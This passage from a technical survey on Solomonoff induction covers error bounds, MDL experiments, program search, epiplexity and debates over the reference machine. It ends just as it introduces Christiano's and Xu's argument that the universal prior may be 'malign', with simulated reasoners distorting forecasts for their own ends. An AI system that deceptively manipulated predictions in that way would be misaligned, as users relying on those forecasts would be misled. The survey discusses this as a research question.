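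Li and Teng suggest that their results help explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks and badly on some rare tasks. They cite a similar pattern in distillation, where a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Michal Lukasik and colleagues, among others, found that distillation can improve average results while worsening them for under-represented groups. These patterns are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that this kind of approximation error causes them. Suwandi states that such bounds do not explain the behaviour of a trained network.

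### Test data unlike the training data

Between the average and the single worst source lie test sets that contain some sources more often than the training data did. Suppose no source is more than C times as common in testing as in training. Li and Teng prove that the average extra error is at most

0.69 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²,

which is of order log C + Cη. The comparison is with an ideal mixture that already uses the test weights. Even the exact training mixture may pay the log C part, since it has to learn from the data which sources are now common. The Cη part comes from imperfect optimisation. With C = 1 we recover the average case. If all the test data come from one source of weight w, then C = 1/w, which recovers the worst case.

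For a family of sources, such as programs that do arithmetic, C depends on the family's total share of the training data. Individual members can be arbitrarily rare, as long as we average the error over the family. If the family makes up a millionth of the training data and η is 0.001, the limit on its average extra error is about 900. Adding examples until the family makes up 1% of the training data lowers this limit to about 6, if we still reach the same η. It also raises the limit for sources drawn with the original weights from 0.0007 to about 0.016.

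Li and Teng see this as a reason to add targeted or synthetic examples of important but rare tasks. The same calculation covers fine-tuning with replay, which means training a finished model on a mix of new data and some of the old. A larger share of new data tightens the worst-case bound for the new task and loosens it for the old ones. Suwandi cautions that such bounds do not imply that moving training data from one source to another would improve the predictions.

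An agent can shift its own data because its actions affect what it sees next. Suwandi extends the worst case to this setting and finds extra error of order κη × 2^K, where κ is the largest factor by which any situation is more common in use than in training. If the agent always takes an action that it tried in only 1% of training runs, κ may be 100, and the extra error on a 10-bit source could rise from one unit to about 100. Planning makes such a shift more likely, because a planner prefers actions for which its model predicts good results, including those where the prediction is too optimistic.

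Changing the reference machine also shifts the weights. If the change alters every source's complexity by at most c bits, it can multiply a source's weight by up to 2^c. Rescaling the weights to sum to one can contribute another factor of 2^c. So C may be 4^c, and the average extra error is of order c + 4^c × η. With the exact mixture, η is zero and only the first term remains. With an approximate predictor, a 10-bit interpreter can multiply η by about a million, and a 100-bit one by about 10^60. A network trained to be near-ideal for one programming language may therefore have no useful guarantee for another.

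### When the learner picks one hypothesis

The results so far concern predictors that imitate a mixture. In *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied how much worse MDL, which instead chooses a single hypothesis at each step, predicts when optimisation is poor. They score a hypothesis by adding λ times its length to the length of the data encoded with it. λ sets how heavily complexity counts, and standard MDL has λ = 1.

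If the chosen hypothesis always scores within b bits of the best, and λ is at least 1, the total squared error is at most

336 × λ × 2^(b/λ) / w.

This bound is finite, but with λ = 1 it doubles with each extra bit of slack. Some examples come close to this growth rate, so a better proof would not help much. A heavier penalty on complexity would help more. With b = 10 bits of slack, raising λ from 1 to 7 cuts the factor λ × 2^(b/λ) from 1,024 to about 19.

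Always getting within 1% of the best score is a weaker guarantee in the long run than getting within 1,000 bits. Li and colleagues show that an optimiser with the 1% guarantee can have infinite total error, because 1% of the score keeps growing with the data. For example, encoding a fair coin's tosses as if it landed heads 55% of the time takes only 0.7% more bits than using the true probability, so in the long run a 1% tolerance doesn't exclude that hypothesis. The learner could go on predicting 55% for ever, adding 0.005 units of error with each toss.

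Too light a penalty on complexity also makes the total error infinite. With λ = 1/2, a hypothesis that stores a million coin tosses scores about 500,000, whereas the true hypothesis scores about a million. The learner can therefore memorise the past and predict each new toss with complete but unjustified confidence.

### Where the gap comes from

A trained network may fall short of the mixture because of its design, its optimiser or a lack of training data. Li and Teng limit the combined effect. They fix the length n of the sequences and train on m of them. The expected extra error, averaged over sources, is at most

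representation error + optimisation error + A × n × e^(−cm),

where A and c are positive constants that depend on the mixture and on n. The last term is the effect of having only a finite sample. A perfect optimiser would remove only the second term.

The outcome has to be measured in squared error because the expected log loss may be infinite. Suppose a learner is predicting a fair coin and has only two candidate models, one that always predicts 0 and one that gives 1 a probability of a quarter. If all the training tosses happen to be 0, the learner picks the first model and has an infinite loss as soon as a 1 appears. The chance of 20 training tosses all being 0 is about one in a million, but any nonzero chance of an infinite loss makes the expected loss infinite.

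The finite-sample term shrinks exponentially as m grows, but the proof requires every possible sequence to have appeared about as often as expected. For sequences of 256 bits, this takes more than 10^153 training examples, and Grau-Moya and colleagues used 64 million. The theorem therefore can't explain why networks predict well after so little training. Any explanation would have to use some property of the networks or the data that the theorem leaves out.

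### Protecting the rare sources

If the training data can be sorted into categories, one remedy is to measure the gap in each category and train to reduce the largest, rather than rely on a single average. Li and Teng show that a gap of η within a category limits the average extra error there to 0.69η, however rare the category is. The network doesn't need the labels after training. But the guarantee covers only categories that someone has thought to define, and within each it still limits only the average error.

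Another option is to train on a higher power of the log loss, which penalises large losses on rare data more heavily. In the earlier construction, a loss of about a million bits with probability 2^(−30) raised the average loss by only 0.001, but it would raise the average squared loss by about 1,000. When training minimises the p-th power to within η, Li and Teng replace the η/w term with (η/w)^(1/p), plus a term that grows with the logarithm of n. For p = 2 and a 30-bit source, this reduces the η/w term from about a million to about 1,000. However, η now measures the excess in the squared loss, and keeping that below 0.001 is far harder. If each sequence has a log loss of about 1,000 bits, its squared loss is about a million, so training must achieve a relative accuracy of one part in a billion.

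A more basic difficulty is that the training sample may omit low-weight sources. A source with weight 2^(−30) has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once among 64 million training sequences. If it never appears, even perfectly minimising the training loss does not directly test how well the network predicts it.

The tape-counting method with an NP oracle avoids this problem because it is accurate on each individual sequence. For a 1,000-bit source that runs within the time limit, the method's total squared error is at most about 694. A similar guarantee from low average loss would require η to be below about 2^(−990), which no feasible number of samples could confirm.

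## Is the optimiser what holds practical learners back?

Better optimisation would bring some learners closer to ideal prediction, but only where the best-scoring solution is also a good predictor. On some tasks, ordinary training misses such a solution by a wide margin. On others, bad predictors get better scores than the exact one under the usual training objectives, so a stronger optimiser would make the forecasts worse. On real data, the learner's earlier training and computing time often seem to matter at least as much as optimisation.

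### Building the right answer by hand

When a trained network predicts badly, either the optimiser missed the best-scoring solution or the best-scoring solution is itself a bad predictor. If the task is simple enough for someone to build a perfect network by hand, we can find out which by comparing the two networks on the objective, the score that training tries to improve. The optimiser is at fault if the perfect network scores better than the trained one, and the objective is at fault if it scores worse.

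Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ran this test on transformers. They first proved that there is an objective whose best solution compresses nearly as well as possible. A transformer can act as an interpreter for a universal machine, with the program stored in extra symbols placed before the input. The objective is the program's length plus the remaining log loss. As the number of layers and the length of the input grow, the lowest possible total comes within a constant of the best that any program could achieve. The constant may be large, so the theorem guarantees little about a network of ordinary size.

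Gradient descent needs a smooth objective, so Shaw and colleagues built a version in which each parameter has a range of plausible values. The penalty for a parameter grows as its range departs further from a shared prior made of several bell curves. Parameters that cluster around a few common values therefore have small penalties, and one that has no effect on the output can have none.

They tested this objective on parity, where the network must decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. They also used a compiler to turn a short parity program into a transformer that computes parity perfectly.

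| Starting point | Objective | Cost of the parameters | Log loss in training | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not counted | 25 bits | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 240 bits | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

All three networks labelled the training strings perfectly, but the two that started from random weights did little better than guessing on new, longer strings. The hand-built network's description was about 3,000 times shorter than that of the network trained on the same objective. The objective therefore favoured the right solution, but the optimiser failed to find it.

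Shaw and colleagues saw the same failure in a much smaller network that only had to copy its input. The shared prior had collapsed into a single bell curve, which removed most of the reward for clustering. Researchers may be able to prevent that collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient descent can never find such solutions. It is still the clearest evidence in this literature that the optimiser can be the obstacle, and it counts against the claim that gradient descent is a good global optimiser.

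### When the exact answer gets a worse score

The same test has also exposed bad objectives. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studied a simple artificial language in which every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It found that the exact solution is not an optimum of the usual objectives, even with dropout, early stopping or penalties on large parameters. Under MDL, which also counts the bits needed to describe the network, it was an optimum.

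*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to six languages. For each, the researchers obtained a recurrent network that gives every possible next symbol its true probability. They put this exact network into a population of random ones and ran a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes small random changes to networks and keeps those with better scores. If the objective is right, the search should end with a network at least as good as the exact one.

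The table shows how far the final network's log loss on test strings exceeded the best possible, for four of the languages.

| Language | MDL | Penalty on absolute size | Penalty on squared size | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
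| A small fragment of English | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

On the fragment of English, the search without a penalty found a network whose training loss was 4.0% below that of the true source. The network had memorised chance patterns in the sample, and its test loss was 39.4% too high. A stronger optimiser would have memorised more. Abudy and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may succeed with ordinary objectives partly because it optimises them imperfectly.

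They also ran gradient descent on three of the languages, starting from exact or nearly exact networks. On matched parentheses, the excess test loss rose from 0.8% to 5.0% with a penalty on absolute size and to 4.4% with a penalty on squared size. They left out MDL because it changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

The penalty on squared size has the same form as weight decay, which Musat linked to Kolmogorov complexity. But Musat's theorem assumes that every parameter has the same fixed precision. Abudy and colleagues store parameters as fractions, so a small number can take many bits to store. For example, 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but it is stored as 1117/50,000, while 0.1 is stored as 1/10. A penalty on size therefore favours 0.02234, whereas MDL favours 0.1 because its fraction is shorter to write.

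MDL replaced the exact network for parentheses and brackets with a slightly wrong one. The new network took 327 bits to describe instead of 579 and added only 9 bits to the loss on the training strings, so it had the better MDL score on this small training set. If the extra loss grew in proportion to the amount of data, the exact network would score better again with about 29 times as much data.

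More seriously, the network that MDL chose for the fragment of English gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. Its test loss would have been infinite if the researchers hadn't replaced zeros with 10^(−10). Any method that keeps a single hypothesis runs this risk, however well it optimises.

These experiments suggest that the objective is what holds learners back, but only when the data set is small and fixed. When every training sequence is a fresh draw from a mixture, as in the work on random programs, the network with the lowest expected log loss is the ideal predictor. The search can also be hard even with a good objective. The genetic algorithm didn't have to find the answer, because it was already in the starting population. An earlier search under MDL by Lan and other colleagues learned several languages perfectly but failed on parentheses and brackets. Abudy and colleagues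 attribute that failure to the limits of the search.

### Compressing one puzzle at a time

Most neural networks learn from a large data set before they make any predictions. CompressARC, from Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), instead starts afresh on each puzzle and learns only by compressing it. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a visual benchmark. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

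Liao and Gu imagine a short program that prints every grid in the puzzle, including the missing answer. The program may print anything in the answer grid, but it must reproduce the other grids. If it is short enough, it probably uses the hidden rule, and so prints the right answer.

Searching all programs would take too long, so CompressARC uses one fixed template. A small neural network turns random noise into grids, and gradient descent adjusts both the network's parameters and the distribution of the noise. The score has two parts:

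- the KL divergence between the adjusted noise and standard noise, which measures how much information about the puzzle the noise carries
- the log loss on the known grids.

In one puzzle, each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 of the 2,000 training steps, the network had copied the lines between the boxes. By step 350, it was colouring most boxes correctly. At the end, the noise contained little except the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

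CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle. A standard image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75%. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card.

The score leaves out the network's 76,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take about 1.2 million bits, whereas a 30 × 30 grid of ten colours takes about 3,000. CompressARC therefore doesn't find a short program in the literal sense. Its success depends heavily on the network's design, which Liao and Gu worked out by hand using the training puzzles. For example, the network treats all colours alike, and treats a rotated puzzle the same way as the original.

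CompressARC's failures also suggest that its design limits it. On one puzzle that requires continuing a pattern towards the middle of the grid, it extended the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guessed. Liao and Gu attribute this to the network's layers, which can extend patterns only over short ranges. A better optimiser could not add an operation that the network lacks. More computing time did help, as the share of puzzles solved rose during training.

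Prior knowledge helped more. OpenAI's o3, a language model trained on much of the internet, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, though on a different set of puzzles. Large models have improved a good deal since then. A simple search through hand-written rules scored 40% on a third set. Both o3 and the search started with knowledge that CompressARC lacked, such as common patterns in images or a set of likely rules.

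### Asking language models for short programs

A language model that can write code might search for short programs directly. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave models 128-byte sequences of text, sound or DNA and asked for the shortest program that prints each one. It also used sequences generated by random programs in a small language designed for the test, so that a short program was sure to exist.

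GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a correct program for 54.2% of the text samples and 44.7% of the artificial sequences. On average, its correct programs were longer than the same data compressed with gzip, a common tool. Yoran and colleagues read a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a Meta model, and found that more than 95% of those for natural data essentially copied out the input.

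The researchers then trained their own models on a million pairs of artificial programs and outputs. The larger model found a correct program for 92.5% of new artificial sequences. It compressed these data to 38% of their original size, compared with 59% for gzip, according to the test's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*. For natural sequences of 128 bytes, the model found a correct program at most 0.1% of the time.

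When a model fails on the artificial data, its search is at fault, because a short program exists and the model didn't find it. The specialised model's success shows that training can replace much of that search for one family of programs. Its collapse on natural data suggests that what it learned was specific to that family. The language it writes programs in is also limited and lacks recursion, so some regularities in speech or text may have no short program in that language.

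The natural sequences are also a poor test of search, because 128 bytes of speech may have no program much shorter than the recording. Gzip reduced such samples of 8-bit sound only to 62% of their size, compared with 40% on a megabyte. The results are old too. In June 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original paper's models, and coding models had become far stronger by then.

### How much a search can learn from a score

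Better optimisers still need information to guide their search. Many program searches learn about a candidate only from its score, such as how many symbols of the data it reproduces. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) examines how much this restriction hinders the search. The effect depends on the coupling width, which is the largest number of choices in a program that must all change together before the score changes.

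In one family of problems that Silva analyses, a program has k yes-or-no choices, grouped into blocks, and the score rises only when a whole block is right. With 20 choices and blocks of one, the best search needs 11 tries on average. Blocks of five raise this to 63, and a single block of 20 raises it to about 524,000. In the last case, every partly correct program scores no better than a completely wrong one, so even the best search cannot tell from the score whether it is getting closer. The theorem does not cover gradient descent, which also uses the slope of the score, but that slope is zero where the score is flat.

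Knowledge about the problem can replace the search. In a related family, every program but the correct one scores zero, but a few steps of arithmetic on the first output reveal all the hidden choices. Silva proves a general limit on such savings. For certain problems in which only an exact match scores,

bits of structure supplied + log₂(candidates still to test) ≥ about K(s),

where s is the data. Each bit of structure at most halves the remaining search. Levin search already makes this exchange when it reuses a library of old programs. Silva shows that, under these conditions, no search by score can get better terms in the worst case.

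Silva also built a search engine that works out part of a program from the data and tests the rest. It accepts only programs that are shorter than the observed data and correctly predict unseen terms. It succeeded on 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that follow simple local rules. One success was a 74.5-bit program for 500 chaotic-looking bits from an automaton called Rule 30.

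The success rate of 61% overstates the engine's performance, because many of the automata produce identical sequences. The engine solved 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences, or 29%. Some failures were timeouts, which faster search might fix. In others, the engine's methods couldn't reach any short program. Silva proves that the engine's shortcut must miss many targets, and that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method fails in a similar way on some targets.

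Evolutionary systems guided by language models get their structure from what the model has learned about code. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It keeps a population of programs, uses language models to suggest changes, scores the results and builds on the best ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly evolved programs that are themselves search methods. The language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, was then needed only to design the search, which an ordinary computer could run with little compute.

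Other groups have built on the idea. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that gets good results for its cost from models with downloadable weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a similar system to the combinatorics problem of fitting as many 1s as possible into a table without creating certain forbidden patterns. Language models have evidently made program search practical for some hard problems, at least where a computer can score each attempt quickly.

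However, people usually use these searches to find a good answer to a stated problem rather than a short explanation of data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length only as one way to keep the population of programs varied, separate from the score. Someone who wanted forecasts could score programs by description length instead.

Even on well-defined problems, choosing the score takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve, a powerful optimiser, still spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

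### Counting the size of the model

Description length includes the model itself, but many reports of good compression leave it out. Decompressing a file requires the network that compressed it, and including a network the size of Chinchilla would make a one-gigabyte file far larger. The same network would add proportionally very little to a dataset thousands of times that size.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, looked for models small enough to save more space than they take up. They trained transformers of 0.8 to 40.3 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or mixtures of these, and used them to compress one gigabyte of new data of each kind. Counting the model's own size, the best one reduced sound to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC, a format designed for sound.

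They also compared their models with a transformer by Fabrice Bellard that starts untrained and learns from the file as it compresses it. The decompressor can repeat the same learning, so the file doesn't have to include the parameters. This transformer compressed the sound to 51% of its original size. Its code length is its total log loss from an untrained start, and the theory scores the universal mixture in the same way. The pre-trained model's small advantage came from a great deal of extra data.

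That advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of data. For example, small transformers that had never trained on sound failed to beat standard compressors on it. A model trained on text, images and sound did almost as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone. So more varied data helped where a lower loss on the original data would not have. Size probably matters too, since what the much larger Chinchilla learned from text carried over to images and sound.

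OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the company's Parameter Golf contest, in which entrants had to fit a language model and its training code into 16 megabytes and train the model in ten minutes on eight processors. More than 1,000 people took part. According to CodeSOTA's *parameter golf*, the best entry needed 1.0565 bits per byte of new text, 14% less than the starting model's 1.2244.

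Better optimisation contributed to the gains, but so did changes to almost every other part of the learner. Some entrants tuned the optimiser, and others stored the parameters with less precision, which left room for a larger model. One kept adjusting the model during the test, using only text that it had already predicted. Another ran the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding parameters, much as a loop does in a program.

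General-purpose compressors show the trade-off between compression and computing time more directly. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 entries on sixteen files, eight of which the entrants could not see in advance. Decompressors could be at most one megabyte, which ruled out large pre-trained networks. The compressors that modelled the data more elaborately produced smaller files but took longer. Two of the files came from pseudorandom generators, and the organisers expected that anyone who didn't know the generator's settings would barely be able to compress them.

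A compressor can also fail on data that are easy to generate. LZ78, a classic method, builds up a dictionary of the phrases it has seen. In the long run it reaches the best possible rate on any source whose statistics are stable and can be learned from one long sample. But *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* points out that it never achieves lasting compression on the binary numbers written one after another:

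0 1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

A very short program prints this sequence. LZ78 has no parameters to train, so a better optimiser would make no difference. It can represent repeated phrases but not counting.

### Structure that a limited learner can find

Even a learner that made the best possible use of a fixed amount of computing time would not close the whole gap to Solomonoff induction. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes a way to measure what such a learner could still find. The data's epiplexity is the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. The rest of the description is what looks random to a learner with that limit.

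For example, a learner that can't break the secure generator with a 256-bit seed finds almost no structure in the generator's output, and optimising perfectly within the limit on computing time would not improve the learner's forecasts. This suggests that computing time holds learners back more than the optimiser does, at least on data of this kind.

The measure also helps explain some facts about training that are puzzling if one ignores computing time. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, lists three. One is that models learn a great deal from simulated data and self-play, even though a fixed calculation adds almost no information in the classical sense. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a learner with unlimited time could work out perfect play from them. A limited learner can't, so records of games contain structure that is new to it.

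The order of the data also matters. If a file lists pairs of large primes before their products, a learner can predict each product by multiplying. If the products come first, it has to factor them to predict the primes. Without a time limit, the two versions have nearly the same complexity, because a short program turns one into the other. But for a real learner with limited time, rearranging the file could improve predictions more than a moderately better optimiser would.

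The third puzzle is that people often describe training as matching the distribution of the data, yet trained models acquire skills they can reuse elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues attribute these skills to the structure that a model must store to predict well with limited computation. They stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

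## Would a predictor close to the ideal be a good one?

A predictor close to Solomonoff induction would do well on long sequences that a reasonably short program can generate. On short sequences, its forecasts may depend mostly on the reference machine, and the theory provides no rule for choosing one. Critics also doubt that the theory supports Occam's razor or is useful for building learners. Some of the shortest programs that fit the data may simulate intelligent beings, who might distort the forecasts at important moments.

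### Two machines, two forecasts

Suppose the data are ten 0s, and only two programs fit them: "all 0s" and "ten 0s, then all 1s". On machine A, the first is 3 bits long and the second is 10. On machine B, the lengths are swapped. Both programs predicted the data perfectly, so on each machine the shorter one still has 128 times the weight of the longer one. The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore 128/129 (about 0.992) on machine A and 1/129 (about 0.008) on machine B.

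This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, but an emerald no one has seen yet would have to be blue to be grue. "Green" is simpler than "grue" in English, but it would take longer to define in a language that had "grue" as a basic word.

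If the eleventh bit is a 0, the predictor that uses machine B loses about seven bits, and then its forecasts match those of the predictor that uses machine A. The invariance theorem limits how often this can happen. If a 1,000-bit interpreter lets B run A's programs, B's predictor can make at most about 140 more mistakes of this size than A's. That many mistakes hardly matter over a billion symbols, but with only a hundred observations, the limit would allow one on every forecast.

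Sterkenburg points out that the order in which we choose the data and the machines also matters. For two machines chosen in advance, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the data grow. But if we start with a particular sequence, we can find two machines whose complexities for it differ by as much as we like.

Theorists usually reply that the theory's predictions are only those that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this view and gives the example that after enough 1s, every version of the mixture predicts another 1. This makes the theory objective, but it then gives no prediction for the eleventh symbol when only ten have been seen.

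We could instead agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Everyone could still write programs in their favourite language, counting its interpreter as background information. If the agreed machine also has short interpreters for the few special machines used in the proofs, the exact choice should matter little. However, agreement would only make people's forecasts consistent with one another, not accurate, and the self-play experiments suggest that some universal priors suit natural data far better than others.

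Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proves that the average is the universal mixture for some other machine, so we would still have to decide how much weight to give each machine.

The problem is worse for an agent that acts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any behaviour is optimal on some machine. For example, the machine might give most of the weight to worlds that punish the agent forever if it departs from a certain routine. The agent would then never depart from the routine, so it would never find out that the punishment was imaginary. A pure predictor doesn't get trapped this way, because it sees the next symbol whatever it forecasts.

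### Neth's dilemma

The two main complaints about Solomonoff induction are that its forecasts depend on the choice of machine and that no computer can calculate them. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that all the versions agree in the long run, and the second by saying that computers can approximate the forecasts. In 2022 the philosopher Sven Neth argued that these answers conflict.

The first answer relies on dominance, which means that any universal mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal mixture gives it. Neither mixture therefore rules out anything the other allows, and their forecasts converge with probability one on data from a computable source. But Putnam's construction shows that any computable approximation gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different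 sequences.

The binary digits of π are an example. A mixture that includes a program for π soon predicts them almost perfectly, while context tree weighting never does, so their predictions do not converge with more data. Neth also uses a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. By that theorem, if one predictor gives some probability to an event that another gives zero probability, the first must also give some probability to a future in which the same evidence moves them towards complete disagreement.

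We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But this would assume more about the world than that it is computable, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions. A defender might also say their real prior is the uncomputable one, and the approximations only help them report it. Neth doubts that any physical person or machine could have an uncomputable prior.

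The dilemma is less serious if we fix the length of the data in advance. Suppose a c-bit interpreter lets machine B run machine A's programs, and we give B enough extra time to do so. B's time-bounded mixture then loses at most c bits more than A's, which is the same bound as for the exact mixtures. But nothing guarantees that the forecasts will agree beyond the chosen length.

### Does the theory support Occam's razor?

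Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction justifies a preference for simplicity. The method gives short programs more weight and provably predicts well, but the proof relies on dominance, which only requires every computable source to have some positive weight.

The link between short programs and high probability also depends on how we describe the mixture. In the usual description, we feed the machine tosses of a fair coin. If the coin instead lands 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has probability about 0.35 and a program of three 0s has probability 0.001, so the longer program is about 350 times more likely. Yet for any universal mixture that fair tosses produce on one machine, there is another machine that produces the same mixture from these biased tosses.

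*The Wrong Razor* (2026) makes a similar point about finite sets of hypotheses. Every prior that gives each hypothesis some probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some code. For example, if three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a code that describes them in 1, 3 and 4 bits gives them weights of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.0625. The first hypothesis may be the most complicated by ordinary standards, but it is the simplest in this code. A preference for short descriptions therefore hardly restricts the prior unless we choose the code beforehand.

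Hutter gives a partial answer in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003), where he argues that weights of 2^(−K) are the best choice. If a critic prefers other weights that a 200-bit program can calculate, the critic's guaranteed limit on log loss for any source is at most about 200 bits lower than the universal mixture's. This is because a source with a large weight can be described briefly by its position in the critic's ranking.

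This argument supports simplicity weights as a safe choice for someone who doesn't know what to expect. It doesn't assume that the world is simple, and it gives no reason to think that simple explanations are true more often. It also holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine, so it doesn't determine which of two short explanations to prefer.

### Is it a useful ideal?

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction. Grau-Moya, Hutter and their colleagues went further, writing that the theory "arguably solved the century-old induction problem". On this view, machine learning makes progress by using more computing power to get closer to a known ideal.

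Sterkenburg objects that every predictor we can run counts as an approximation to the ideal. For any such predictor, we can design a universal machine and limit its computation so that the predictor is the only program it runs within those limits. The claim that machine learning is approaching Solomonoff induction would then be true whatever researchers did.

We can avoid this by choosing the machine before looking at the predictor. Li and Teng's η, for instance, measures the distance from one particular mixture, and most predictors will be far from it. But we then need a reason to prefer that mixture, and any such reason is an argument about what kinds of data to expect. Sterkenburg would rather study those expectations directly. Without them, the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and we may not need all this math to reach that advice.

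The ideal is still useful even if the universal prior is not the right prior for the real world. It shows how much a particular limit on time or memory worsens prediction, as in the example of the pseudorandom generator. It also gives researchers an exact target for networks trained on artificial data.

### Guarantees without a universal prior

*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post on LessWrong, suggests probably approximately correct (PAC) learning as an alternative, which doesn't need a universal prior. We choose a set of hypotheses, find the one that best fits a random sample, and prove that it is probably almost as good as the best in the set. This works even if the set doesn't contain the true hypothesis.

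For example, if we test all 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits on 3.5 million independent examples, then with a probability of at least 99.9%, every program's error rate on the sample is within one percentage point of its true error rate. The program with the best score is therefore at most two points worse than the best program in the set.

Unlike Solomonoff induction, PAC learning needs independent examples, but its main assumption is easier to see because someone has to choose the set of hypotheses. The search is no easier, since finding the best of 2^1000 programs is still far beyond brute force, so a strong optimiser would be useful whether or not we accept Solomonoff's prior.

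### What if the world is not computable?

The universal mixture includes only hypotheses that a computer can calculate or approximate from below, and the world might not fit any of them. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai imagines an alien who claims to have a device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program will halt. After thousands of correct answers, we might come to believe the alien. Solomonoff induction would never lead to that belief, because the mixture contains no hypothesis in which such a device exists.

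Dai argues that any formal replacement would have a similar gap. For any probability distribution P, "the first string whose probability under P is less than one in some gigantic number" is a short description of a string, so by Occam's razor that string should not be so improbable. But by definition, P gives it that low a probability. Some people who replied did not accept that a short description should count if no program can use it to find the string.

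Dai also asks whether Solomonoff induction might be good enough in practice, even if it leads to false beliefs. For prediction, it largely is. Even on an uncomputable sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant. One such predictor assumes that the device's outputs will prove correct. If the device indicates that a program will halt and we later run it, this predictor correctly forecasts that it will halt, and the mixture soon makes the same forecasts.

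If people are computable, they can't do much better than the mixture at this task. The difference matters more for decisions that depend on things nobody will ever observe. If the device indicates that a program will run forever, no observation can confirm it, and we can't use a guarantee about observed symbols to decide whether to believe it.

### Predicting everything, or only what matters

Solomonoff induction has unlimited resources for predicting every symbol, but a limited learner has to choose which symbols to predict well. A film of a street may contain millions of bits per second, most of which record leaves, shadows and sensor noise. Whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb might account for one bit. Log loss counts all bits equally, so a small model could improve its score more by learning about leaves than about pedestrians.

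*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* also points out that a search for programs that reproduce the past exactly will usually fail. People instead ignore most of their data and accept models that get some of the rest wrong. Suppose a simple rule correctly predicts 95% of a million bits. A program that uses this rule to print the data exactly must also list the 50,000 errors, which takes about 286,000 bits, and a search that tried programs in order of length would never reach a program that long.

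The problem comes from requiring programs to be deterministic. If the rule instead gives each of its predictions a probability of 95%, its total log loss is about 286,000 bits, the same as the length of the list of corrections, and nobody has to search for the corrections. Several commenters on the post made the related point that full Solomonoff induction handles noise without overfitting. A hypothesis that outputs probabilities doesn't have to grow as random data accumulate.

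But a limited learner that uses probabilities still needs a way to choose which parts of the data to model. One option is to filter the data first. The post gives the example of a cellular automaton in which individual cells follow a complicated pattern but the average density of each region follows a simpler rule. A learner could record and predict only the densities, and the usual guarantee would apply to the new sequence if its source were computable. Someone still has to decide that the densities are what matters, and the theory doesn't help with that choice. A predictor with a small η on raw video could be worse at avoiding pedestrians than one with a larger η.

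### Short programs that contain reasoners

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior might be dominated by hypotheses that make good predictions for a selfish reason. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

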